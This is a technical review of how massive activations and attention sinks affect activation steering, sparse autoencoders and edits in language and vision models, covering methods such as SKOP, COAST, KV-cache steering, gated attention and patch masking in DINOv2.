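Deleting the largest activations made all three models less stable, as the theory predicts. But the theory leaves out attention and normalization, and normalization could also explain the result. If deleting a massive coordinate causes normalization to make the rest of the vector 20 times as large, it also enlarges any part of the attack's disturbance in those coordinates. The experiment didn't test replacing the activations with their averages, which would preserve their size and show whether a constant is enough for robustness.

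Fahradyan and colleagues found unusually large activations on every token in the GPT and Pythia models, a somewhat different phenomenon from the one in Llama 2, where only the first token and a few others have them. In Pythia 1.4B, resistance to attack rose as the activations grew during training, but other changes during training could also explain the rise.

A steering vector is also a disturbance, so if the theory is right, massive activations could make a small edit's effects more predictable but weaker.

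### Should an edit include the first token?

Some researchers leave out the first token when they edit activations or train autoencoders. This is sensible given how massive activations work, but no published experiment appears to compare the same steering vector or autoencoder edit with and without the first token.

The risk depends on the kind of edit. The first token in the earlier example has a massive coordinate of 1,000, and the rest of its activation has length 50.

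- *Adding a vector.* As with the long corner sinks in DINOv2, an added vector changes the first token's direction much less than an ordinary token's, so including the first token may do little harm. Before the massive activation forms, however, the same vector could turn the token away from its trigger direction.
- *Removing a direction.* If a direction of length one has a component of 0.1 in the massive coordinate, that coordinate alone contributes 100 units along it. Removing those 100 units changes the first token's other content by a vector about twice as long as that content.
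- *Replacing the activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction.* A 3% error in the first token's vector is about 30 units, more than half the length of its other content. An error in the massive coordinate itself is less serious unless it is very large.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It replaced activations at different positions with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In layers where the first token's vector is very long, replacing that vector harmed predictions significantly more than replacing those of other tokens, even though its reconstruction was more accurate relative to its size. This supports treating the first token separately, but the paper measured the effect of reconstruction error, not the selectivity of a deliberate edit.

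The first token can also distort the autoencoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 96.66% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 3.89% when the first position is excluded. In the same paper, only 4% of the top features matched in pairs of autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds. Removing the activations' leading direction raised the match to 86%. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, left beginning-of-sequence tokens out of the training data.

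Skipping the first position isn't always enough to exclude massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without a beginning-of-sequence token, Mistral 7B can have them on the first period instead. Adding that token moves them to the start. In Llama 3.1 8B without an added beginning-of-sequence token, removing the first position only reduced the leading direction's share of the variance from 98.24% to 91.25%. Researchers should therefore check for unusually long vectors in the particular model and prompt rather than assume that they are all at position one.

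Steering experiments offer only indirect evidence. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the greatest steering strength it used for different sets of tokens, because stronger steering eventually corrupts the text.

| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
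| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The models' steering limit was lower when the whole prompt was steered. The number of steered tokens doesn't seem to explain this by itself, because the limit was as high for all output tokens as for one prompt token. The cause could be steering the first token or steering the rest of the prompt, which every output token can attend to.

One method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a block of tokens at the start of the prompt rather than excluding them, on the grounds that early tokens have an unusually large influence on what follows. That influence could make an edit more effective, less selective, or both. A researcher could test this by applying one vector at the same strength to every token, to every token except the sinks, and to the sinks alone, then comparing the target and off-target effects in the model's output. Running the test on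 both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B would be especially informative because they react so differently when their massive activations are deleted.

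## Adding steering vectors to language models

Adding a steering vector to a single token can change the tone of a whole reply, because later tokens attend to the edited one. Steering can also hurt performance by disrupting attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the attention queries cut the average score on four unrelated tests from 59.6% to 26.6%. Removing only the part of the vector that drew attention away from important tokens raised the average to 55.5%.

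### How one edit reaches the rest of the reply

A language model chooses each word using the final vector of the latest token. Processing the whole conversation again for every word would be slow, so the model stores each layer's keys and values for earlier tokens in a *KV cache*. It then compares the latest token's queries with the stored keys and collects information from the values.

Suppose a researcher adds a politeness vector to the last prompt token after layer 15 of a 32-layer model. The vector can affect the reply in three ways:

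- *Immediately.* It continues along the residual stream to the readout. It also changes the token's queries in layers 16 to 32, so those layers collect information from different earlier tokens.
- *Through the cache.* The token's keys and values in layers 16 to 32 change too, and the cache keeps them. Later tokens that attend to this one receive part of the edit, even if the researcher has stopped steering.
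- *Through the text.* If the edit changes the first word from "No" to "Certainly", the model has to continue from "Certainly".

### How steering moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, isolated the effect on attention by adding a vector r to each head's queries instead of to the residual stream. If kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the number of dimensions in a key and λ is the steering strength, the attention score becomes

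new score = old score + λ(r · kⱼ)/√d

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so attention moves from token a to token b only if r · (k_a − k_b) is negative.

For example, an attention head working on a math problem might give the token for a price a score of 3 and each of 20 filler tokens a score of 0. The price token then receives e³/(e³ + 20), or 50% of the attention. If steering raises the fillers' scores by 1 more than the price token's, the price token's share falls to 27%.

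To measure such shifts, Luo and colleagues defined a head's *focus set* as the fewest tokens that together receive 80% of its attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set had fewer than 30. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a power-seeking persona and compared each head's attention with and without steering at each generated token. The focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of these comparisons, and at least 25 points in 10% of them.

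The model also began to overlook facts in the prompt. With somewhat stronger steering, its accuracy on 100 school math problems fell from 75% to 53%, and it wrongly claimed in 11% of its answers that necessary information was missing. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15, but the steered model replied that the cost was not provided.

### Removing the harmful part of the vector

A researcher can't simply remove every part of r that changes attention, because a query affects a head's output only through the attention weights. When Luo and colleagues removed directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, is more selective:

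1. *Find the focus sets.* Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and record which tokens each head focuses on.
2. *Compare the keys.* For each head, subtract the keys of other tokens from those of focus tokens, and average the products of these differences with themselves to get a matrix Σ. The leading eigenvectors of Σ, the columns of a matrix U, are the directions in which the two groups differ most.
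3. *Remove those directions.* Replace r with r − UUᵀr, using enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total in Σ.
4. *Correct only the riskiest heads.* Rank the heads by rᵀΣr/|r|², which measures how strongly the vector disturbs the gap between the two groups. Use the corrected vector in the top 20% of heads and the original in the rest.

In the example above, suppose the price's key minus a filler's key is (2, 0) and r is (−0.5, 3). Steering then lowers the gap between their scores by 1, ignoring the factor λ/√d. Removing r's first coordinate leaves (0, 3), which doesn't change the gap, so the price keeps its 50%. r also keeps almost all of its length.

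The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The truthfulness row shows the effect of a vector meant to make answers more truthful, and the other rows average over all four steering targets.

| Score (%) | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (target) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
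| Common-sense questions | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School math | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP recovered almost nine-tenths of the average loss on the four unrelated tests and kept nearly all of the gain in truthfulness.

The correction also makes the vector slightly shorter, which could reduce damage by itself. As a control, Luo and colleagues shrank the original vectors in the same heads to the same length. Truthfulness was about the same as with SKOP (64.5 and 64.1), but average performance on common sense and math was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

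They also split the steering vector in the riskiest heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered those heads with each part separately.

| Vector in the riskiest heads | Change in truthfulness | Change in common sense and math |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +8.4 | −29.1 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | +7.4 | −6.0 |
| Part that SKOP removes | +1.7 | −18.4 |

This is strong evidence that the damage comes from particular shifts in attention. Most of the benefit and most of the harm came from different parts of the same vector.

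The problem was worse in long texts. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes the model put its reply in quotation marks, and asked the model to find a fact hidden in a document. Steering hardly affected retrieval from 1,000 tokens of text, but at 16,000 tokens it reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%, and only 36.4% of replies had the quotation marks. SKOP raised accuracy to 88.2% and the share of replies with quotation marks to 71.6%. Steering may do more harm in longer texts because they have more unimportant tokens competing for attention. The test covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

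### Do attention sinks lose attention?

Luo and colleagues did not report attention sinks separately, so it is unclear whether sinks gained or lost attention. Under their definition, many focus sets probably contain a sink. In nearly half of the heads that Barbero and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives enough attention to make up the whole focus set by itself.

When the focus set's attention drops, the model may therefore be losing information about a price or a name in some heads. In other heads, attention may be leaving a sink, so that a head that normally adds almost nothing begins to add unwanted information. SKOP could help in both cases. A sink's key differs greatly from other keys, so the directions that SKOP removes may mainly be the ones that distinguish the sink.

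The pizza example suggests that tokens with real content lost attention, but unwanted output from heads that had previously attended mostly to the first token could cause similar mistakes. Measuring the first token's share of attention separately, and repeating the correction without that token in the focus sets, would show how much each effect matters.

### Steering through a long conversation

A model that receives a steering vector on every turn accumulates edited keys and values in its cache as the conversation continues. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering Qwen3-8B toward themes such as textures or islands over 20 turns, keeping the cache throughout.

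The experiment compared an ordinary steering vector (the difference between average activations on two sets of examples) with a filtered version and with a written instruction. Another language model rated each reply for theme and fluency from 0 to 2. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first and last three turns of 30 conversations.

| Method | On theme, start | On theme, end | Fluent, start | Fluent, end |
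|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector | 51% | 50% | 65% | 13% |
| Filtered vector | 95% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Written instruction | 91% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

With the ordinary vector, the model got stuck repeating itself, and few of its replies were fluent by the end of the conversation. The written instruction never hurt fluency, but the model followed it less as the conversation went on.

The cache may have contributed to the collapse, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the text. Repetitive replies stay in the conversation and can make further repetition more likely. A useful control would keep the same words but recalculate their keys and values without steering. If the next replies became fluent again, the stored activations would have been responsible.

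The filtered vector shows that a persistent cache doesn't necessarily ruin a conversation. Xenos and colleagues added both vectors to the same model with the same code, so the architecture can't explain the difference in results. The size of the edit may explain part of it, because they tuned the strength separately for each method.

If most of the polite examples are about travel, the difference between polite and ordinary examples will also point toward travel. Xenos and colleagues use a filter to remove what the examples have in common by accident. They start with the average activation for the target concept minus the average for all the concepts in their collection. They then keep only the directions in which the target's activations vary more from the overall average than those of the other concepts.

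In a test of this, about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for those topics, and its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.071, and its score fell by only 12%.

### Editing the cache directly

A researcher can also edit the cache once and then leave the model alone. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values of one token after the model has processed the prompt. For the values V in each layer, the edit is

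V′ = V + cS

where S is a steering vector for that layer and c sets the strength. Later tokens attend to the edited entry, but nothing adds a new vector at each step. According to the paper, this prevents the build-up that makes repeated steering unstable.

Keys are harder to edit than values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that changing both reduced coherence to 27%, so its method changes only the values. Many language models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so combining keys from different positions mixes vectors with different rotations. Values are not rotated. Editing the values in only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing them in every layer.

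Guidance in the cache is not always more durable than repeated steering. *Memory Inception* (2026) compared the two in dialogues where the desired behavior changed partway through. At 24 turns, its cache method matched the new behavior better than a steering vector did in a Qwen3 model (0.651 versus 0.497), but slightly worse in Llama 3.1 8B (1.344 versus 1.380). Both methods did better than a written prompt.

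### Which tokens to steer

The choice of tokens determines how much of the cache an edit changes and which words it affects directly.

| Steered tokens | Edited entries in the cache | Words whose readout includes the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | One token | The first word of the reply |
| All prompt tokens | The whole prompt | The first word of the reply |
| Output tokens | Each new token of the reply | Every word after the first |
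| All tokens | The whole conversation | Every word |

Steering only some tokens also moves attention in a way that steering all of them mostly avoids. Let r_q and r_k be the changes that a residual-stream vector makes to a query and a key. The score before scaling becomes

(qᵢ + r_q) · (kⱼ + r_k) = qᵢ · kⱼ + r_q · kⱼ + qᵢ · r_k + r_q · r_k

If every token receives the vector, the last two terms are the same for every token j, so softmax cancels them. The cancellation is not exact in models such as Llama, which rotate the keys by position, making qᵢ · r_k different for each token. If only the output tokens receive the vector, the last two terms are added only to the scores for output tokens and can draw attention toward the reply or away from it.

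In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared steering one token, five tokens and every token, starting each time at the last prompt token. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with targets that included politeness, sentiment and the format of a final answer.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the intended effect and did less damage to general abilities than steering every token, though steering every token sometimes produced a stronger effect. The short edits could also influence the format of an answer that came after long reasoning.

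A stronger edit to one token can partly replace weaker edits to many. If a later token gives attention aᵢ to each token i in a steered group S, the strength β that has a similar effect at a single token j is

β = λ(Σ aᵢ)/aⱼ, with the sum over all tokens i in S

For example, if five steered tokens receive 4% of the attention each, steering only one of them needs five times the strength. If token j receives 10% and the other four receive 2.5% each, steering only token j needs twice the strength. The formula assumes that steering doesn't change the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength the formula predicted reproduced one head's output better than the other strengths Zhu and Zhu tried.

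They did not determine whether a short edit's effect lasts because of the cache or because of the words the model has already written. A model steered on one token can begin a refusal with "Sorry", and that word alone might be enough to keep the refusal going.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tested 25 evenly spaced strengths within a range that depended on the steering setup, and recorded when the target concept appeared and when the text broke down. The maximum for each setup is an experimental setting, not a measured safety limit, so text can break down well below it.

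A steering strength multiplies a vector, so the size of the edit also depends on the vector's length. A strength of 5 on a vector of length 10 and a strength of 50 on a vector of length 1 both add a vector of length 50 to a token's activation. A fair comparison of token positions would use the same vector at each position, raise its strength until the same share of replies became incoherent, and then compare the intended effects.

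### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues mapped the side effects of steering in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model toward about 50 behaviors and, for each one, measured all 67 behaviors on their list. They added each vector to every token at five strengths, and a separate model scored the replies from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviors, they fitted a line to the scores to get one entry in a *cross-effect matrix*, which shows how much steering toward behavior A changes behavior B.

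Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single pattern, in which many vectors made replies either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Differences in length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

When steering toward each of two behaviors significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

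The similarity between two steering vectors is symmetric, so it can't predict a pair with asymmetric side effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and ordinary cosine similarity at most 19%. Low similarity to the vector for refusing requests also didn't indicate that a steering vector would leave refusals unchanged.

Adding a steering vector for behavior A can strengthen behavior B even if adding B's vector weakens A. This is possible because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that determines how strongly the model expresses it. Suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model expresses each behavior according to its activation's dot product with (1, −1) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Each vector strengthens its own behavior, but A's vector also changes B by +0.5, while B's vector changes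 A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects without steering the model. They trained a probe rⱼ to recognize each behavior in ordinary text. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for steering behavior i and measuring behavior j is

forecast = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

The forecast's rank correlation with measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39 on unseen steering vectors, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

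The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behavior it affected. Ranking behaviors by how much other steering vectors had changed them identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. But that ranking requires many steering experiments, while the forecast needs only ordinary text.

The best predictor of steering side effects can also depend on the model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which of 300 autoencoder features in each of four models would steer with few side effects. Crowding among feature directions was the best predictor in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M, the best predictor of changes to other features was how broadly a feature directly affected next-word scores.

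### Choosing a less disruptive edit with COAST

COAST is the steering method from Nguyen and colleagues that spares heavily used directions. If h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and t is the target direction, COAST chooses the new activation x that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with |x| = 1 and t · x = α

Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over many ordinary tokens, so it is large in directions where activations are usually large. It is a different matrix from the Σ in SKOP. α sets how closely x must align with the target. COAST starts from a plain rotation toward the target and improves it in small steps that keep both the length and the alignment fixed.

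Suppose an activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is the target and has to reach 0.6. The model uses the second coordinate much more heavily than the third, and Σ weights changes to them by 9 and 1 respectively.

| Edit | New activation | Weighted change outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rotation | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.155 |
| COAST | (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) | 0.065 |

COAST moves the activation further overall, but most of the extra movement is in the direction that the model uses less.

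The gains in real models were small. The table gives averages over many steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, plain rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, plain rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

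COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than simply adding a vector at the same steering success. Plain rotation did almost as well as COAST, so most of that advantage probably comes from controlling the activation's length and alignment rather than from the statistics in Σ. If the sample used to compute Σ includes the first token, that token's massive activations could dominate Σ.

### Architecture or overlapping concepts?

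When a researcher steers attention queries, the damage depends on both the model's architecture and the steering vector. In softmax attention, raising one token's score takes attention from the others. How much attention moves depends on the overlap between the steering vector and the differences among keys. SKOP prevented most of the damage by changing only the vector.

The same approach worked in Gemma 2 9B, whose layers have an extra normalization step that Llama 3.1 8B lacks. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, query steering lowered Gemma's average on the four unrelated tests from 57.0% to 24.8%, and SKOP brought it back up to 50.0%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the extra normalization did not prevent the drop.

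For vectors added to the residual stream, the evidence for overlapping concepts is stronger. When Xenos and colleagues kept the model and cache the same, text steered with a vector that had less unrelated content stayed fluent for much longer. Overlap could also explain why a vector works on some prompts and not on others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, removing the part of a vector that did not match the change a prompt needed kept the text coherent at higher strengths, though the target concept also appeared later.

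Overlap between steering vectors accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in side effects, so it can't be the whole explanation. Ong and colleagues' forecasts improved when they included the layers after the edit. For new steering vectors, the rank correlation rose from 0.25–0.34 to 0.35–0.39. Those layers contain attention, feed-forward networks and normalization, so the improvement doesn't show which of them spread the edit.

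A researcher could measure how much a politeness vector's side effects depend on changes in attention weights. They would add the vector to the residual stream while running the model on a fixed text, but hold every attention weight at its value from the unsteered run. Side effects that disappeared would have depended on changes in those weights, and the rest would have come through the values, the feed-forward networks or the readout.

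## Architectures changed to remove sinks and separate global from local information

A learned gate on the output of each attention head nearly eliminates attention sinks in language models without making their predictions worse. In an image model, the same kind of gate removed the null sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. So removing one route for an edit to spread can strengthen another. The researchers measured accuracy, sinks and patch vector quality, but not the selectivity of edits.

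### A gate instead of a sink

A head with nothing to add normally needs a null sink. *Gated attention* gives the head another option. After the head has computed its weighted sum of values, the model multiplies each number in the result by a learned factor between 0 and 1:

outputᵢ = σ(W xᵢ) ⊙ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here xᵢ is token i's normalized vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5 and −4.6 to 0.01. Suppose a head spreads its attention over three irrelevant tokens and gets the vector (4, 2). With a gate of 0.01 on both coordinates, it adds only (0.04, 0.02), so it doesn't need a sink.

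*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The production language model Qwen3-Next uses this design.

Not every gate works. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter language model with different gates:

| What the gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
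|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Token's current vector | one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Token's current vector | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Token's current vector | one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | one per coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Position in the text | not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
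| Which word the token is | not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

To remove sinks, the gate has to depend on the token's current vector, and each head needs its own gate. A constant gate can weaken a head everywhere but can't turn it off for particular tokens. A shared gate can't turn off one head while leaving another on, which probably explains why the model with a shared gate kept two-thirds of its sinks. That model's largest activation still shrank by more than 90%, which is more evidence that sinks and massive activations can occur separately.

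In the same experiments, shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1% but raised perplexity to 11.3. Training the model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 lowered the ratio to 13.0% with no change in perplexity, but the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470. Deleting that model's massive activations might therefore do even more damage, despite its low sink ratio.

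The formula implies that a gate can block an edit or amplify it. Suppose a researcher changes one token's value by 8 units, and a second token gives it 90% of its attention. Without a gate, the head's output for the second token changes by 7.2 units. With a gate of 0.05 on every coordinate, it changes by 0.36. But the gate depends on the second token's vector. If a steering vector added to that token raises the gate's input from −4.6 to 0, the gate rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and lets through 50 times as much of the head's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured perplexity, sinks and activation sizes, so their results can't show which effect is more common.

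### How a gate changes training

Kim and colleagues examined what a gate does to the gradients that train the model. The gradient for a token's value adds up contributions from every later token that attends to it:

gradient for vₛ = Σₜ αₜₛ (gₜ ⊙ δₜ)

Here gₜ is token t's gate and δₜ is the gradient at its gated output. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and their gradients all have length 1 and the same direction. Without gates, the first token's value receives a gradient of length 500, while an ordinary token that gets 0.1% of each one's attention receives a gradient of length 1. If the later tokens' gates were all 0.1, the first token's gradient would shrink to length 50.

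Kim and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter language model with and without gates:

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention on the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Gradient for the first token's value, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Size of massive activations | 320 | 67.4 |

Earlier research suggests that the large gradient at the first token causes massive activations to develop during training. These results fit that explanation but don't establish which of the three quantities caused the others to fall, because all three fell together.

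In a second test, Kim and colleagues isolated the gate's immediate effect on the gradient. They took a trained model with about a billion parameters, kept the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recalculated the first token's gradient as if every gate were fully open. The gradient was much larger, though some increase is expected because every gate value is below 1. The test doesn't show that smaller gradients prevent a sink from forming.

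They also asked whether the gate mainly weakens the patterns that sinks create or shrinks everything alike. The gate preserved 4.7% of the squared length in directions closely aligned with sinks and 4.4% in weakly aligned directions, so the raw shrinkage was almost the same. A difference appeared only when they rescaled every feature to a standard size before and after the gate. By that measure, the sink-aligned directions kept 74.0% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. The gate does weaken sink patterns more than others, but in this model it mostly shrinks everything.

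### A separate pathway for shared information

A gate replaces null sinks but does nothing for a head that uses a sink to send the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues therefore added a *global pathway* to each layer, which works in two steps:

1. *Combine the tokens.* Attention pooling with a learned query produces one shared vector, g = Σⱼ πⱼ V xⱼ, where πⱼ is token j's weight and V is a learned matrix.
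2. *Send the result back.* Each token i receives γᵢ O g, where O is another learned matrix and γᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token.

All tokens receive multiples of the same vector, as they do from a broadcast sink. But g has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it.

A model with this pathway can still broadcast through attention, so Fesser and colleagues also penalized the part of attention's output that all tokens share. If attention adds oᵢ to token i, the penalty is

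penalty = |average of oᵢ|² / average of |oᵢ|²

If attention adds (3, 4) to one token and (3, −4) to another, the average is (3, 0) and the penalty is 9/25 = 0.36. If it adds (3, 4) to both, the penalty is 1. Because the penalty is a ratio, just making attention's output smaller doesn't lower it.

The first test used the small two-layer model that has to copy one token's content to all the others. With the pathway alone, the model still broadcast through attention, and the most-attended token in the second layer received 91% of the attention. Adding the penalty reduced this to 6%.

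Fesser and colleagues also edited a simpler version in which every token received the shared vector g at full strength. Removing attention's output in the second layer left the error at 0.365, while removing the pathway's output raised it to 1.654. Replacing g with its value from another input moved every token's output toward the answer for the other input.

This swap tests an edit, and it only partly produced the intended change. The average change had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the intended one, so a component about 60% as long as the whole change was perpendicular to the intended direction. The pathway gave the correct source token only 65% of its weight on average, so g probably also contained some content from other tokens.

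#### What happened in an image model

Fesser and colleagues then trained four versions of a large Vision Transformer on ImageNet photographs without labels. After training, they used simple classifiers to test the class token on ImageNet categories and the patches on two segmentation datasets, ADE20K and VOC.

| Version | Null sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K score | VOC score |
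|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The gate increased broadcast sinks about 40-fold, and more than half of the gated model's sinks were on the class token. Adding the pathway and penalty removed 86% of those broadcast sinks. The number of sinks is a poor guide to feature quality, because the pathway and penalty without the gate produced the fewest sinks but the worst features, losing 5.3 points on ImageNet and 7.4 on VOC.

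The increase in broadcast sinks seems reliable, because gating still raised the count from 0.02 to 1.56 under a stricter definition that requires a sink to receive at least half of every token's attention. The pathway and penalty lowered that count to 0.31. The drop in null sinks is less certain, because the standard model had almost none under the stricter definition.

The accuracy comparisons are weaker because Fesser and colleagues trained each version only once, for 50 epochs of a schedule meant to last 100. The two versions with the pathway also started with a much larger scaling factor on the output of each attention and feed-forward layer (1 instead of 0.0001). The full combination did well with the larger factor, so the factor alone can't explain the pathway's poor results, but it could have contributed to them.

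A separate comparison of gates and registers is more reliable because each version had three training runs. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same across versions, but on ADE20K segmentation the standard model scored 16.6, the model with registers 18.7, the model with gates 18.6, and the model with both 20.0. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the training and testing procedures were different.

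The paper reports no edits to these image models, so we don't know whether any of the four versions is easier to edit. In a head with a broadcast sink, one changed value can reach every token, which suggests that gating could make some edits less selective. But for a typical image, only about 1% of the 368 heads examined have the sinks counted here, and the gate may reduce what each token receives from them.

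### Stopping patches from attending to the class token

Ma and colleagues restricted an existing route for shared information, the attention that patches give to the class token, instead of adding a new route as the global pathway does. In the large DINOv2 model, patches that later become abnormal give the class token unusually high attention around layers 13 to 15. Their vectors grow sharply from about layer 17, and the class token starts attending heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

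A simplified calculation shows how such patches could come to resemble the class token. If every patch gives the class token at least a fraction ε of its attention in each layer, each layer multiplies the relative distance between a patch and the class token by at most 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.4, at most 33% of the original distance remains after five layers. The calculation omits normalization and the feed-forward networks, and it doesn't explain why the vectors become so long.

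To test the cause directly, Ma and colleagues capped how much attention any patch could give the class token in every layer. They redistributed the excess to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The attention figures in the table are shares of the class token's attention in the last layer.

| Cap | None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of abnormal patches | 523 | 354 | 289 | 173 | 124 |
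| Length of object patches | 56.7 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 |
| Attention to abnormal patches | 28.6% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Attention to object patches | 41.5% | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Abnormal patches were always shorter under a tighter cap. This is good evidence that attention to the class token helps cause the problem, but weaker evidence that the class token's information does, because the cap also changes how much attention the other tokens get. For example, if the tightest partial cap lowers a patch's attention to the class token from 0.40 to 0.1, its attention to every other token rises by half. Keeping the attention weights fixed and replacing the class token's value with its average would separate the two explanations.

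The effect also depends on the model. A complete block shortened the abnormal patch vectors by 76.3% in the large DINOv2 model and 88.9% in the giant one, but by only 18.0% in OpenCLIP. But the same block raised OpenCLIP's segmentation score by seven points, so shorter vectors are probably not the main reason for the improvement.

#### Three repairs

Ma and colleagues turned this finding into three repairs for finished models. All of them block patches from attending to the class token in every layer:

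- *Masking* does only that, with no training.
- *Surgery* also changes the patches' values in a few layers. It uses 500 images to find directions that consistently contribute a lot to the class token's value, then subtracts α times a patch's component along each of those directions if the component is positive.
- *Fine-tuning* also adjusts the weights, with a penalty when a few patches attend to the class token far more than the rest. For DINOv2, this took 1,000 training steps, and a second term kept the class token close to its original value.

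For a single direction, surgery turns a component c into (1 − α)c, so an α above 1 reverses the component's sign instead of just removing it. Ma and colleagues used α = 2 for the large DINOv2 model, which turns a component of 3 into −3, and α = 7 for OpenCLIP, which turns it into −18. The results improved, but the edited values may be quite unlike any the model normally produces.

The table compares the repairs to registers. The first column gives the percentage of photographs in which a method that uses no labels located an object. The other columns give segmentation scores out of 100.

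| | DINOv2, locating objects | DINOv2, segmentation from attention map | OpenCLIP, segmentation from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 55.2 | 33.4 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 59.3 | 40.5 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 61.3 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| Register added after training | 64.6 | 64.6 | 35.1 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 52.0 | – |

The middle column measures how well the class token's attention map outlines the object. A better outline doesn't mean the model is easier to edit. Lappe and Giese found that a clean map can be almost unrelated to what the class token receives.

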